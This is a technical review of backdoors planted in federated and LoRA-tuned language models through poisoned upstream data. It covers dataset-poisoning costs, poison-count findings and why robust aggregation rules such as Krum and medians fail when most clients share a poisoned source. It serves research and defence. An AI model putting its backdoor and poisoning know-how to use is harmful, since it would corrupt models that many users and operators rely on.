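# Backdoors in federated learning from poisoned upstream data: attacks, defences and what their guarantees assume

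## Federated learning, backdoors and the places where a fault can enter

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing it over. Each party, or client, may be a phone, a hospital or a company. It trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where what people type includes passwords and private messages, a good reason not to copy it all to a data centre.

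Keeping data private to each client also means that only the client can check it. If someone plants bad samples in that data, the server can look for signs of them only in the client's model update. This makes backdoors hard to detect. A backdoor is a learned association that makes a model give an output the attacker chose when a trigger (a word, phrase, style or visual pattern) is present, and behave normally otherwise.

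Most research on federated backdoors puts the attacker inside the federation. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setting as an honest server with several malicious participants. But an honest client can still hold poisoned data if it took that data from a dataset, platform, vendor or generating model that someone had tampered with, and several clients may well have used the same source. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studies this case. In its threat model, the server and all the clients follow the rules, and the attacker only places bad samples where clients will collect them. A client that has collected some of these samples is called an affected client.

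### One round of training

A round begins when the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model weights, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ then runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent on its own samples: it takes a small batch, works out which way to move the weights to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), takes a step, and carries on until it has made a set number of passes over its data. It uploads its new weights, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server averages what it receives:

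$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of samples on client $k$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in the average, so a client with twice the data gets twice the weight. This rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. Subtracting $w_t$ from both sides gives a weighted average of the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, the form mostly used in work on defences.

If each client takes a single gradient step on all its data, averaging the results gives exactly the model that one computer would have got from a step on the pooled data, because the gradient is a sum over samples and can be computed in parts. This no longer holds when clients take more local steps, since each client's weights have by then moved towards fitting its own data. Averaging still works surprisingly well, provided that the clients start each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues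 averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When the two started from the same weights and trained on different sets of 600 images, the averaged model had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone.

Client datasets usually differ. One user writes about football and another about tax, and neither user's text is representative of the whole population. Researchers call such data heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). This variation matters for security because an honest client with unusual data also sends an unusual update.

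Federations also vary widely in size. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, distinguishes cross-device systems from cross-silo systems. In a cross-device system, the server draws a few thousand phones from hundreds of millions and may never select the same phone twice. In a cross-silo system, a limited number of organisations take part in most rounds.

### LoRA and federated instruction tuning

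Large language models are too big for most clients to retrain in full. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition $BA$, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is very small. For a square matrix of side 4,096, a rank of 4 reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to about 33,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method reduced the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

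Instruction tuning trains a language model on pairs of instructions and good answers. Zhang, Vahidian and colleagues (2023) were the first to do this with federated learning, in *Towards Building the Federated GPT*. Each client trains $A$ and $B$ on its own instructions and uploads only those two matrices, which the server averages with FedAvg. They split a public set of about 15,000 instructions among ten clients, some of which had no examples of certain kinds of task. *CFLoRA* (2026) explains that averaging the $A$s and the $B$s separately does not give the average of the products $BA$, so "plain averaging" is a slightly loose description of what happens to the model here. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are both 1 on one client and both 3 on another, the products average to 5, but the product of the averages is 4.

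### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

In a standard example from image classification, an attacker adds a small visual artefact to some training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". The model learns to connect the artefact with birds, so anyone can later make it label a picture of a green car "bird" by adding the artefact. In text, the trigger can be a nonsense string or an ordinary word, such as "Firstly", one of the triggers Zhao and colleagues tested.

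Nguyen and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a sum of two errors to minimise. In slightly fuller notation it is

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(\varphi(x)),\,\tau(y)\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $L$ measures the error, $\varphi$ inserts the trigger and $\tau$ swaps the right answer for the attacker's. The first sum asks for good behaviour on ordinary data $D$, the second for the planted behaviour on the poisoned set $D_p$. A malicious client pursues this sum on purpose. An affected client pursues it too, without knowing, because its training set contains both kinds of sample and training treats them alike.

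Four quantities recur in the experiments:

- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output.
- Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. Some papers call it main accuracy.
- The poison ratio is the share of one client's training samples that are poisoned.
- The affected share, ρ, is the fraction of all clients that hold any poisoned samples.

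If clients hold equal amounts of data and every affected client has the same poison ratio, the poisoned share of all the training data is ρ times the poison ratio. "Ten per cent poisoned" can refer to any of these three quantities, so it helps to check which one an experiment held fixed.

A backdoor hardly shows in clean accuracy because an ordinary test set contains no triggers. Clean accuracy would fall only if learning the backdoor had made the model worse on ordinary inputs, and mostly it doesn't. Zhao and colleagues raised the poison ratio in all the clients of a federation and found that clean accuracy fell only marginally. The usual explanation, which *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also adopts, is spare capacity, which means that a large network has room for both the ordinary mapping from questions to answers and an extra one from trigger to target. Most of the training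 samples also still have the right answers. A good test score is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* gives the same warning about training accuracy, whether measured for the whole model or client by client.

However, if the trigger appeared in every test input, the backdoored model's test score would collapse. A common word such as "Firstly" would presumably lower the score only slightly.

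### Where the fault can lie

A backdoor in the final model can have entered at any of five places. What the server could have noticed depends heavily on which.

| Where the fault lies | Who is honest | What the attacker controls | What the server can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A client's behaviour | The server and the other clients | Everything the client sends, in every round | The client's false updates, next to honest ones |
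| All of a client's data | The server and all clients | The client's whole dataset, but not its training | A correctly computed update from bad data |
| Part of many clients' data | The server and all clients | Some of the samples at each affected client | Updates that mix ordinary learning with a pull towards the backdoor |
| The starting model or server-side data | The server and all clients | Material that the server obtained from elsewhere | The suspect material itself, and ordinary client updates |
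| The server | The clients | The averaging and the model that goes back to clients | Everything it receives; the clients see only the model it returns |

Researchers in distributed computing call misbehaviour by a participant a Byzantine fault. A Byzantine client may send arbitrary messages, coordinate with others and adapt as training goes on. It can ignore the training procedure and, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, overstate how many samples it has to gain weight in the average.

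Poisoned data is in one respect a weaker threat than a malicious client, because a malicious client could deliberately send any update that an honest client computes from bad data. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) notes that Byzantine faults therefore include data poisoning as a special case. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* says that any defence against Byzantine updates can also serve against poisoned data, but this holds only for as many clients as the defence can tolerate. A defence that tolerates three malicious clients out of ten also tolerates three clients with bad data, but its guarantee does not cover ten clients with bad data. The same survey notes that data poisoning may reach far more clients than direct manipulation of updates could, especially among phones, and this is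 the concern when clients share an upstream data source.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also distinguish two ways a client's data can be corrupted. With fully poisoned local data, all the samples of up to $f$ out of $n$ clients may be corrupt, as when a company buys its whole training set from one compromised vendor. With partly poisoned local data, up to $b$ of the $m$ samples at every client may be corrupt, and nobody knows which ones. This can happen when companies each mix a popular web dataset into their own records.

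In both cases the attacker stands outside the federation. Zhao and colleagues, in *ProtegoFed*, speak of a "malicious user" as opposed to a malicious client: someone who can alter the data they supply in any way they like, but has no hand in how clients preprocess it, in local training or in the averaging. Often such an attacker also gets only one try, because the samples are in place before training starts, whereas a malicious client can watch the model change and adjust. (A platform from which clients keep collecting new data would give more chances.)

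A fault can also enter through the starting model. In federated instruction tuning, the server first gives every client the same pre-trained model. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks on pre-training data whose effects persist even when later fine-tuning uses clean data. If the model was poisoned this way, every client starts with the same flaw, so comparing clients with one another does not reveal it. The server can, however, examine the model, and any data of its own that it uses in training, without asking clients for private samples.

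A compromised server can insert anything into the model. Remedies such as cryptographic proofs that the server averaged the updates correctly do not protect against updates that were already poisoned.

### What secure aggregation hides

The table's entries for faults at clients are based on the assumption that the server can inspect each update separately. Many systems deliberately prevent this because updates leak information about the data used to compute them. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word in its vocabulary. If each parameter changes only when the user has typed its word, anyone who reads the update can list the user's recent words.

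Their protocol lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose two clients hold 3 and 5, agree on a mask of 40 and count modulo 100. The first uploads 3 + 40 = 43, and the second uploads 5 − 40 = −35, which is 65 modulo 100. The server can infer nothing about either update from its upload alone, but the masks cancel when it adds the two uploads, giving 108, which is 8 modulo 100. In the full protocol, clients also keep encrypted shares of one another's secrets so that the server can still compute the sum when some phones drop out. A second mask protects a client whose upload arrives after the server has counted it as missing.

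A server that has only the sum of the updates cannot rank them, cluster them or throw out the odd one. Goldblum and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they call it "impossible to screen incoming models for corruptions" under such masking. Researchers have approximated the geometric median, a robust kind of average, with several runs of the protocol, and a client can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update stays below a size limit. However, a size limit probably does little about an affected client, because its update comes from normal training and has no reason to be unusually large. Clients can still examine their own samples before training, and the server can still test the combined model, though without knowing the trigger.

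### One hundred poisoned samples, placed differently

In this example, ten clients hold 100 samples each, and 100 of the 1,000 samples are poisoned with the same trigger and target. Every row below uses the same poisoned samples.

| Placement | Affected clients | Affected share ρ | Poison ratio at each affected client | Poisoned share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one client | 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 10% |
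| Twenty in each of five clients | 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| Ten in every client | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Suppose that clean samples are much the same across clients, and that each client takes one step on all its data. Let $c$ be the average gradient on clean samples and $p$ the average gradient on poisoned ones. If one client holds all the poison, nine clients send $c$ and one sends $p$, so the server's average is $0.9c + 0.1p$. If every client holds ten poisoned samples, each sends $0.9c + 0.1p$ and the server's average is the same, so the placement of the poison makes no difference under plain averaging.

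How the poisoned samples are distributed affects whether a server can remove them by comparing clients. In the concentrated case, one update differs from nine that agree, and dropping that client removes all the poison and no clean samples. In the scattered case, the ten updates are identical, so comparing them can't single out any client. A rule that excluded every affected client would leave no clients and discard 900 clean samples. If every affected client counts as faulty, there is one faulty client in the first case and ten in the second. The usual honest-majority condition, that fewer than half of the clients are faulty, already fails in the middle row.

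The exact equality under plain averaging is an idealisation. Real clients take many steps per round, and in the concentrated case the one affected client trains only on poisoned samples, so its model may move much further towards the backdoor than any client's does in the scattered case. But its weight in the average is still only a tenth. Arithmetic alone can't determine how these two effects balance or which placement gives the higher attack success rate.

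## Studies of real data sources: can one poisoned source reach many clients?

A shared source can backdoor a federation only if someone gets poisoned samples into it and several clients take data from it. Both steps happen before federated training starts. Researchers have measured the first fairly well for datasets collected from the web. The evidence for the second consists of plausible arguments and a few indirect measurements.

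### How honest clients come to hold the same data

According to *ProtegoFed* (Zhao et al.), organisations usually collect training data for language models by saving conversations with their users, taking datasets from third parties and gathering examples through crowd-work platforms. *ProtegoFed* gives the example of the code editor Cursor, which trains on users' code unless they switch on a privacy mode.

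These practices differ in how much data clients end up sharing. Clients share the most when they download the same public instruction set, because they all get the same samples, including any poisoned ones. Clients that use the same annotation vendor or crowd-work platform probably get different samples, but one worker may have written some for each of them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that an attacker could infiltrate such contractors, but say the practical feasibility of this is less well studied. Clients that train on logged conversations share the least, because each company saves what its own users type. To poison several companies' logs, an attacker would have to use each company's product in turn.

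Clients can also share a source without knowing it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found that people rarely download the largest image datasets whole and mostly use them to build smaller ones. The Public Multimodal Dataset and LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consist almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion captioned pictures. Two clients that train on differently named datasets may therefore depend on the same web pages. Text datasets can overlap in the same way. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and all of the WikiText dataset.

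None of these studies measured how much data the clients of a real federation have in common. Zhao and colleagues base their argument on how companies collect data, and their experiments divide public datasets among simulated clients.

### What it would cost to alter a web dataset

Many image datasets are too large or too legally risky to publish as files. Instead, the maintainer publishes a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. If a web domain on the list lapses, an attacker can register it and serve different pictures from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content. The attacker can change only the pictures, since the captions are part of the published list.

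According to Carlini and colleagues, an attacker spending under $60 a year could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets they priced. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. For $1,000, the share would have been at least 0.01% to 0.61%, depending on the dataset, according to the paper's table (its text gives 0.02% to 0.79%). Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed. In PubFig, from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, from 2022. But even when COYO-700M was first released in August 2022, anyone with $1,000 could already have bought control of 0.1% of it, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in that time.

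To find out whether so little control would matter, they replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. Attacks meant to make the model misclassify a particular picture worked 60% of the time, and attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a particular harmless picture as unsafe worked over 90% of the time. These success rates don't carry over directly to backdoors, because each attack targeted one chosen picture, while a backdoor has to work on any input that contains the trigger.

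The same study has the best available evidence on how many people one altered source would reach. The researchers bought some of the lapsed domains, returned an error to every request, and counted the visitors that were clearly downloading a whole dataset. They found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The most popular dataset, Conceptual Captions 3M, was downloaded at least 29 times a month. Nobody knows whether any of these downloaders belonged to a federation.

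Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because dataset builders work from snapshots that it makes twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits and snapshots, without making any edits themselves, to estimate that a well-timed attacker could get bad text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's documents. The median for the other languages they examined was 8.2%, and the highest was 25.3%. They call the calculation conservative, but also expect editing limits and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

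These two weaknesses would affect a federation differently. Clients that download images from the same list in different years may get different pictures, so only the later downloads would contain the poison. Clients that use the same Wikipedia snapshot all get the same poisoned text, whenever they download it.

### What maintainers changed, and what hashes can't fix

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers before publishing, and six datasets (four from the LAION family, Conceptual Captions 3M and Conceptual 12M) now come with a cryptographic hash of each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. They also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the downloading tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. A client that uses the option discards any picture that differs from the one the maintainer saw, which stops split-view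 poisoning completely.

Checking hashes also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Websites often resize and re-encode images, which changes their hashes. A client that checks hashes loses around 60% of the images still online, so some clients will presumably prefer not to check. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

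For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. The researchers say they notified Wikipedia, but they do not report any change to its procedure.

A hash shows only that the content has not changed since the maintainer recorded it. If it was already poisoned, it will pass every client's check. Content from the general web is harder still to check because there is no trusted earlier copy to compare it with. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), Victoria Graf and colleagues showed in 2026 that poisoned content can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines.

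### Small shares and false medical claims

Researchers used to state the amount of poison as a share of the training data. For example, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Eric Oermann and his team at NYU Langone replaced 0.001% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the Pile, a large public text collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors.

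This attack has no trigger, so it is not a backdoor. The false claims appear when someone asks about the subject, and a tester who asked the right medical questions could find them. The team's countermeasure also relies on the claims appearing in the model's answers. It compares those answers with a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between medical concepts, so nobody has to find the bad text in the training data. It would do little against a backdoor that produces gibberish or a hidden command, because neither contains a medical claim to check.

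For hospitals that train a model together, the result is mostly relevant to the starting model, because a flaw in it reaches every client, even those whose own records are clean.

### How many poisoned documents are enough?

If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, larger training sets are harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

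They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard training set had about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They compared the perplexity of the model's text (roughly, how improbable it is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

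The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues calculate that an attacker who altered 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough for the largest model.

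One likely reason is that a rare trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text doesn't teach the model to ignore it. A false claim about a drug, by contrast, has to compete with correct articles on the same drug.

Federated instruction tuning is closer to their fine-tuning experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and found that going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples made little difference to the attack success rate. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the planted behaviour was to answer in German. Here 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The curve they fitted to these results is

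$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned samples in it. To keep the success rate constant as $n$ grows, $0.9^{\beta}$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/\ln(n/2)$. Going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises $\ln(n/2)$ from 6.2 to 10.8, and about five more poisoned samples make up for that. They warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact number means little, but it gives an idea of how weak the dependence on dataset size was.

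The number of poisoned samples needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each step. In a dataset of 1,000 samples, the number needed for an 80% success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the learning rate fell. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor, at different speeds in different runs. Training the backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo on just 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers made the attack much weaker but didn't eliminate it. This test favours the defender, who would not normally know which behaviour to train against.

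### Later tests of the constant count

*SilentCall* (2026) confirms the main finding for a more practical kind of attack, a backdoor that makes an AI agent call a tool without the user noticing. Across 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But the number needed was much higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

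Model size also matters, and larger models are worse for the defender. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested up to 50 poisoned examples and found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer of them than one with 1.5 billion. The experiments trained LoRA matrices, as most federated instruction tuning does. However, at the higher numbers of poisoned examples, each result for the larger model comes from a single run.

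Models need more samples to learn complicated triggers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes triggers made of several strings that must all be present. With ten strings, most runs had not learned the backdoor well enough after 10,000 samples.

Hu and colleagues published the hardest test so far in October 2026. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then put them through the usual later stages of training on clean data to make them command-line agents. The planted behaviour was to run the attacker's command. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran it at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string. With the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure was 1.4%, from a single run.

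So ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed had almost no effect here. This doesn't contradict them, because Hu and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of text and so could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text. The result does show that 250 is the number for one very simple behaviour, measured before any later training. The finding that adding clean data does little to protect a model has held up. The number of samples an attacker needs has to be measured for the specific behaviour and training method.

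### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in two datasets by searching for domains that had changed both owner and pictures. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They checked a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. This is mild evidence that nobody had used the method by then. The search didn't cover other ways of poisoning a dataset, and it might have missed an attacker who changed only a few pictures.

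Deployed federations are harder to study. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared 14 software platforms for federated learning and found that 11 list no protection against poisoning. The other three offer rules that limit the influence of outlying updates. Some of the 14 are only simulators, and a company may add its own defences, so the comparison is better evidence of what is available by default than of how well any particular federation is protected.

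Chen and colleagues also think that research exaggerates the danger, and their argument is a good one for malicious clients. Suppose a server picks 10 of 100 clients at random in each round. To have a 99% chance that at least four of the ten are malicious, an attacker would have to break into at least 71 of the 100 devices. Chen and colleagues conclude that real attackers will control far fewer clients than many experiments assume. This reasoning doesn't work for a shared source, because if all the clients download the same dataset, reaching 71 of them takes no more effort than reaching one.

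None of these studies documents an upstream backdoor in a deployed federation. This is weak evidence that none exist, because the studies of federations considered other attacks or ran simulations, and a backdoor leaves ordinary test scores almost unchanged.

### Dividing 250 documents among 25 clients

Suppose 25 clients hold 10,000 samples each. If a vendor divides a batch with 250 poisoned samples evenly among them, each client gets ten poisoned samples, or 0.1% of its data. If they all download the same public set instead, each gets all 250. The table also gives the figures for 90 poisoned samples, the top of the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and for 1,000, the number at which attacks began to succeed often in *SilentCall*.

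| Poisoned samples in the source | Per client, if the source is divided | Per client, if everyone copies the source |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 3 or 4 (about 0.04%) | 90 (0.9%) |
| 250 | 10 (0.1%) | 250 (2.5%) |
| 1,000 | 40 (0.4%) | 1,000 (10%) |

If the constant count held for the whole federation, any defence that works inside a single client would struggle with the amounts in the middle column, because ten bad samples among 10,000 are very hard to spot. The right-hand column is probably more realistic for public datasets. It also gives the attacker much more poisoned data, and its middle row is slightly above the roughly 2% at which Zhao and colleagues first saw a backdoor appear in a federated test.

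But Souly and colleagues did not test federated training, and their count may not carry over. They noticed that a model needed more poisoned samples when many of them came in the same batch, and suspect that it needs a certain number of consecutive training steps on poisoned data. In a federation the 25 clients take their steps in parallel, so ten poisoned samples at each client might do less than 250 used to train one model in sequence. Later rounds with unaffected clients could also weaken the backdoor, as clean training did in their experiments. Repetition could instead strengthen it, because clients usually train on the same data in many rounds, whereas the fine-tuned models in the study saw each sample once. Given the evidence on data sources, an attacker could plausibly get the same poison to many honest clients cheaply, but only experiments with actual federated training can show whether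 a backdoor forms and survives the averaging.

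## How robust aggregation and client filtering work, and what they assume

When a server uses plain averaging, a single malicious client can take control of the model. For example, if nine of ten equally weighted clients send the number 1, the tenth can make the average −5 by sending −59. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this attack works against any rule that adds up the updates using fixed weights. To tolerate even one malicious client, the server has to treat an update differently depending on what the other clients send.

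Robust aggregation rules limit the influence of outlying updates, while client filters exclude suspicious clients and average the rest. Both require the server to judge what a normal update looks like, usually without a clean example. Most methods therefore treat the majority's updates as normal. This is reasonable when a few clients are malicious, but if most clients have taken data from the same poisoned source, these methods will treat poisoned updates as normal.

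### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two malicious clients can defeat a server that, instead of averaging the updates, picks the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends an update very far from the rest, which pulls the mean of all the updates towards it, and the other sends an update at that new mean. This second update has the smallest total squared distance, so the server picks it.

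Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant updates. (They named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire.) With $n$ clients, of which the server wants to tolerate up to $f$ faulty ones, it works like this:

1. For each update, the server computes the squared distance to every other update.
2. It adds up only the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances. The sum is the update's score.
3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards the others.

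A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so the server wastes less of the clients' work. Both versions treat an update as suspicious if it is not close to a group of other updates.

The proof for Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so ten clients can include three faulty ones. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) changes one step of the procedure and relaxes the requirement to $n > 2f$, which allows four. In general, no rule can improve on this limit, called the honest-majority condition, because once half the clients are faulty the server cannot tell which half to believe.

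Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true gradient, and that they don't vary too much compared with the gradient's length. The "true" gradient is the gradient of whatever loss the honest clients' data defines. If all the clients draw their samples from the same poisoned collection, their updates centre on the gradient of a loss that falls as the model learns the backdoor. The proof's conditions can all still hold, in which case Krum follows that gradient.

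### Medians and trimmed means

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that treat each coordinate of the update (each model parameter) separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the middle of the values that the clients sent for a parameter. For the trimmed mean, it removes the highest and lowest fraction β of the values, then averages the rest. Both rules limit the influence of extreme values, and one client's values can be extreme in some coordinates and ordinary in others. The median requires that fewer than half of the clients be faulty. The trimmed mean also requires β to be at least as large as the faulty share, or some faulty values can survive the trimming.

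Yin and colleagues measure success by how close the trained weights are to those that minimise the expected loss on a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, from which all the normal machines draw their samples. They treat $\mathcal{D}$ as the true distribution. If $\mathcal{D}$ were a vendor's poisoned collection, the best weights by this measure would include the backdoor, and a smaller error would mean that the trained model reproduced it more closely.

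The geometric median handles whole updates at once. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) define it as the point $z$ that minimises

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \,\lVert z - w_k \rVert$$

where $w_k$ is the model from client $k$ and $\alpha_k$ its weight. Squaring the distances would give the ordinary mean, in which a client pulls harder the further away it is. Without the square, every client pulls with a strength that depends only on its weight, so sending an enormous vector gains an attacker very little. To compute the point, the server starts with a guess, weights each client by the inverse of its distance to the guess, averages, and repeats. Each repetition is a weighted average, so the clients can carry it out under secure aggregation, at about three times the usual communication cost.

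The geometric median resists corruption of clients that hold less than half of the total weight, though it does so less well as their share grows. If corrupted clients hold a share θ of the weight, its distance from any chosen reference point is at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times that of the furthest uncorrupted client. The factor is about 2.7 for θ = 0.2 and 6 for θ = 0.4, and it grows without limit as θ approaches one half. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly include devices that poison their data before training and then follow the procedure faithfully, which from the server's side looks the same as an affected client.

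### What the guarantee says

Researchers used to prove a separate property for each rule. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, give a definition that covers most of them. Let $f < n/2$. A rule $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any updates $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

$$\big\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \big\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

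where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. In words, the output has to be close to the average of any $n-f$ clients, and how close depends on how much those clients differ from one another. The set $S$ stands for the honest clients. As the server doesn't know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every possible choice.

A smaller κ means a better rule, but κ can never be below $f/(n-2f)$. For ten clients, the formulas in *Fixing by Mixing*, which leave out constant factors, give these values:

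| Rule | κ for f = 2 | κ for f = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.44 | 6 |
| Krum | 1.33 | 3 |
| Coordinate-wise median or geometric median | 1.78 | 9 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.33 | 2 |

All of the rules get much worse near the limit of half the clients. Small differences between them may not be meaningful because the constants are missing.

The definition concerns only vectors, not data, labels or triggers. A rule meets it by staying near an average, whatever that average contains. Suppose that all ten clients are honest but poisoned data has affected most of them. Their average update then moves the model partly towards the backdoor. A rule that stays close to this average meets the definition and still lets the backdoor through.

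The guarantee doesn't apply even if we count the affected clients as faulty. It covers at most $f$ faulty clients, where $f$ must be less than half the total, and here more clients than that are affected.

### Ten clients and one coordinate

Suppose one coordinate of the update measures movement towards the backdoor. Clean clients send 0 and affected clients send 0.1.

| Affected clients out of ten | Plain mean | Median | Mean after trimming two values at each end |
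|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With three affected clients, the median is 0 and removes the backdoor completely. Trimming two values at each end leaves one 0.1 among five zeros, because there are more affected clients than the trimming allows for. With eight affected clients, both robust rules give 0.1, while the plain mean gives 0.08, because the robust rules discard the two clean clients' values as outliers and the plain mean includes them. So when more than half of the clients are affected, a robust rule can make the backdoor stronger than plain averaging would.

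Krum does the same. When set to tolerate two faulty clients, it scores each update by its distances to its six nearest neighbours and favours the lowest score. Each of the eight affected clients has an update identical to seven others, so it scores 0. A clean client's update matches only one other, so its score includes the distances to five affected clients.

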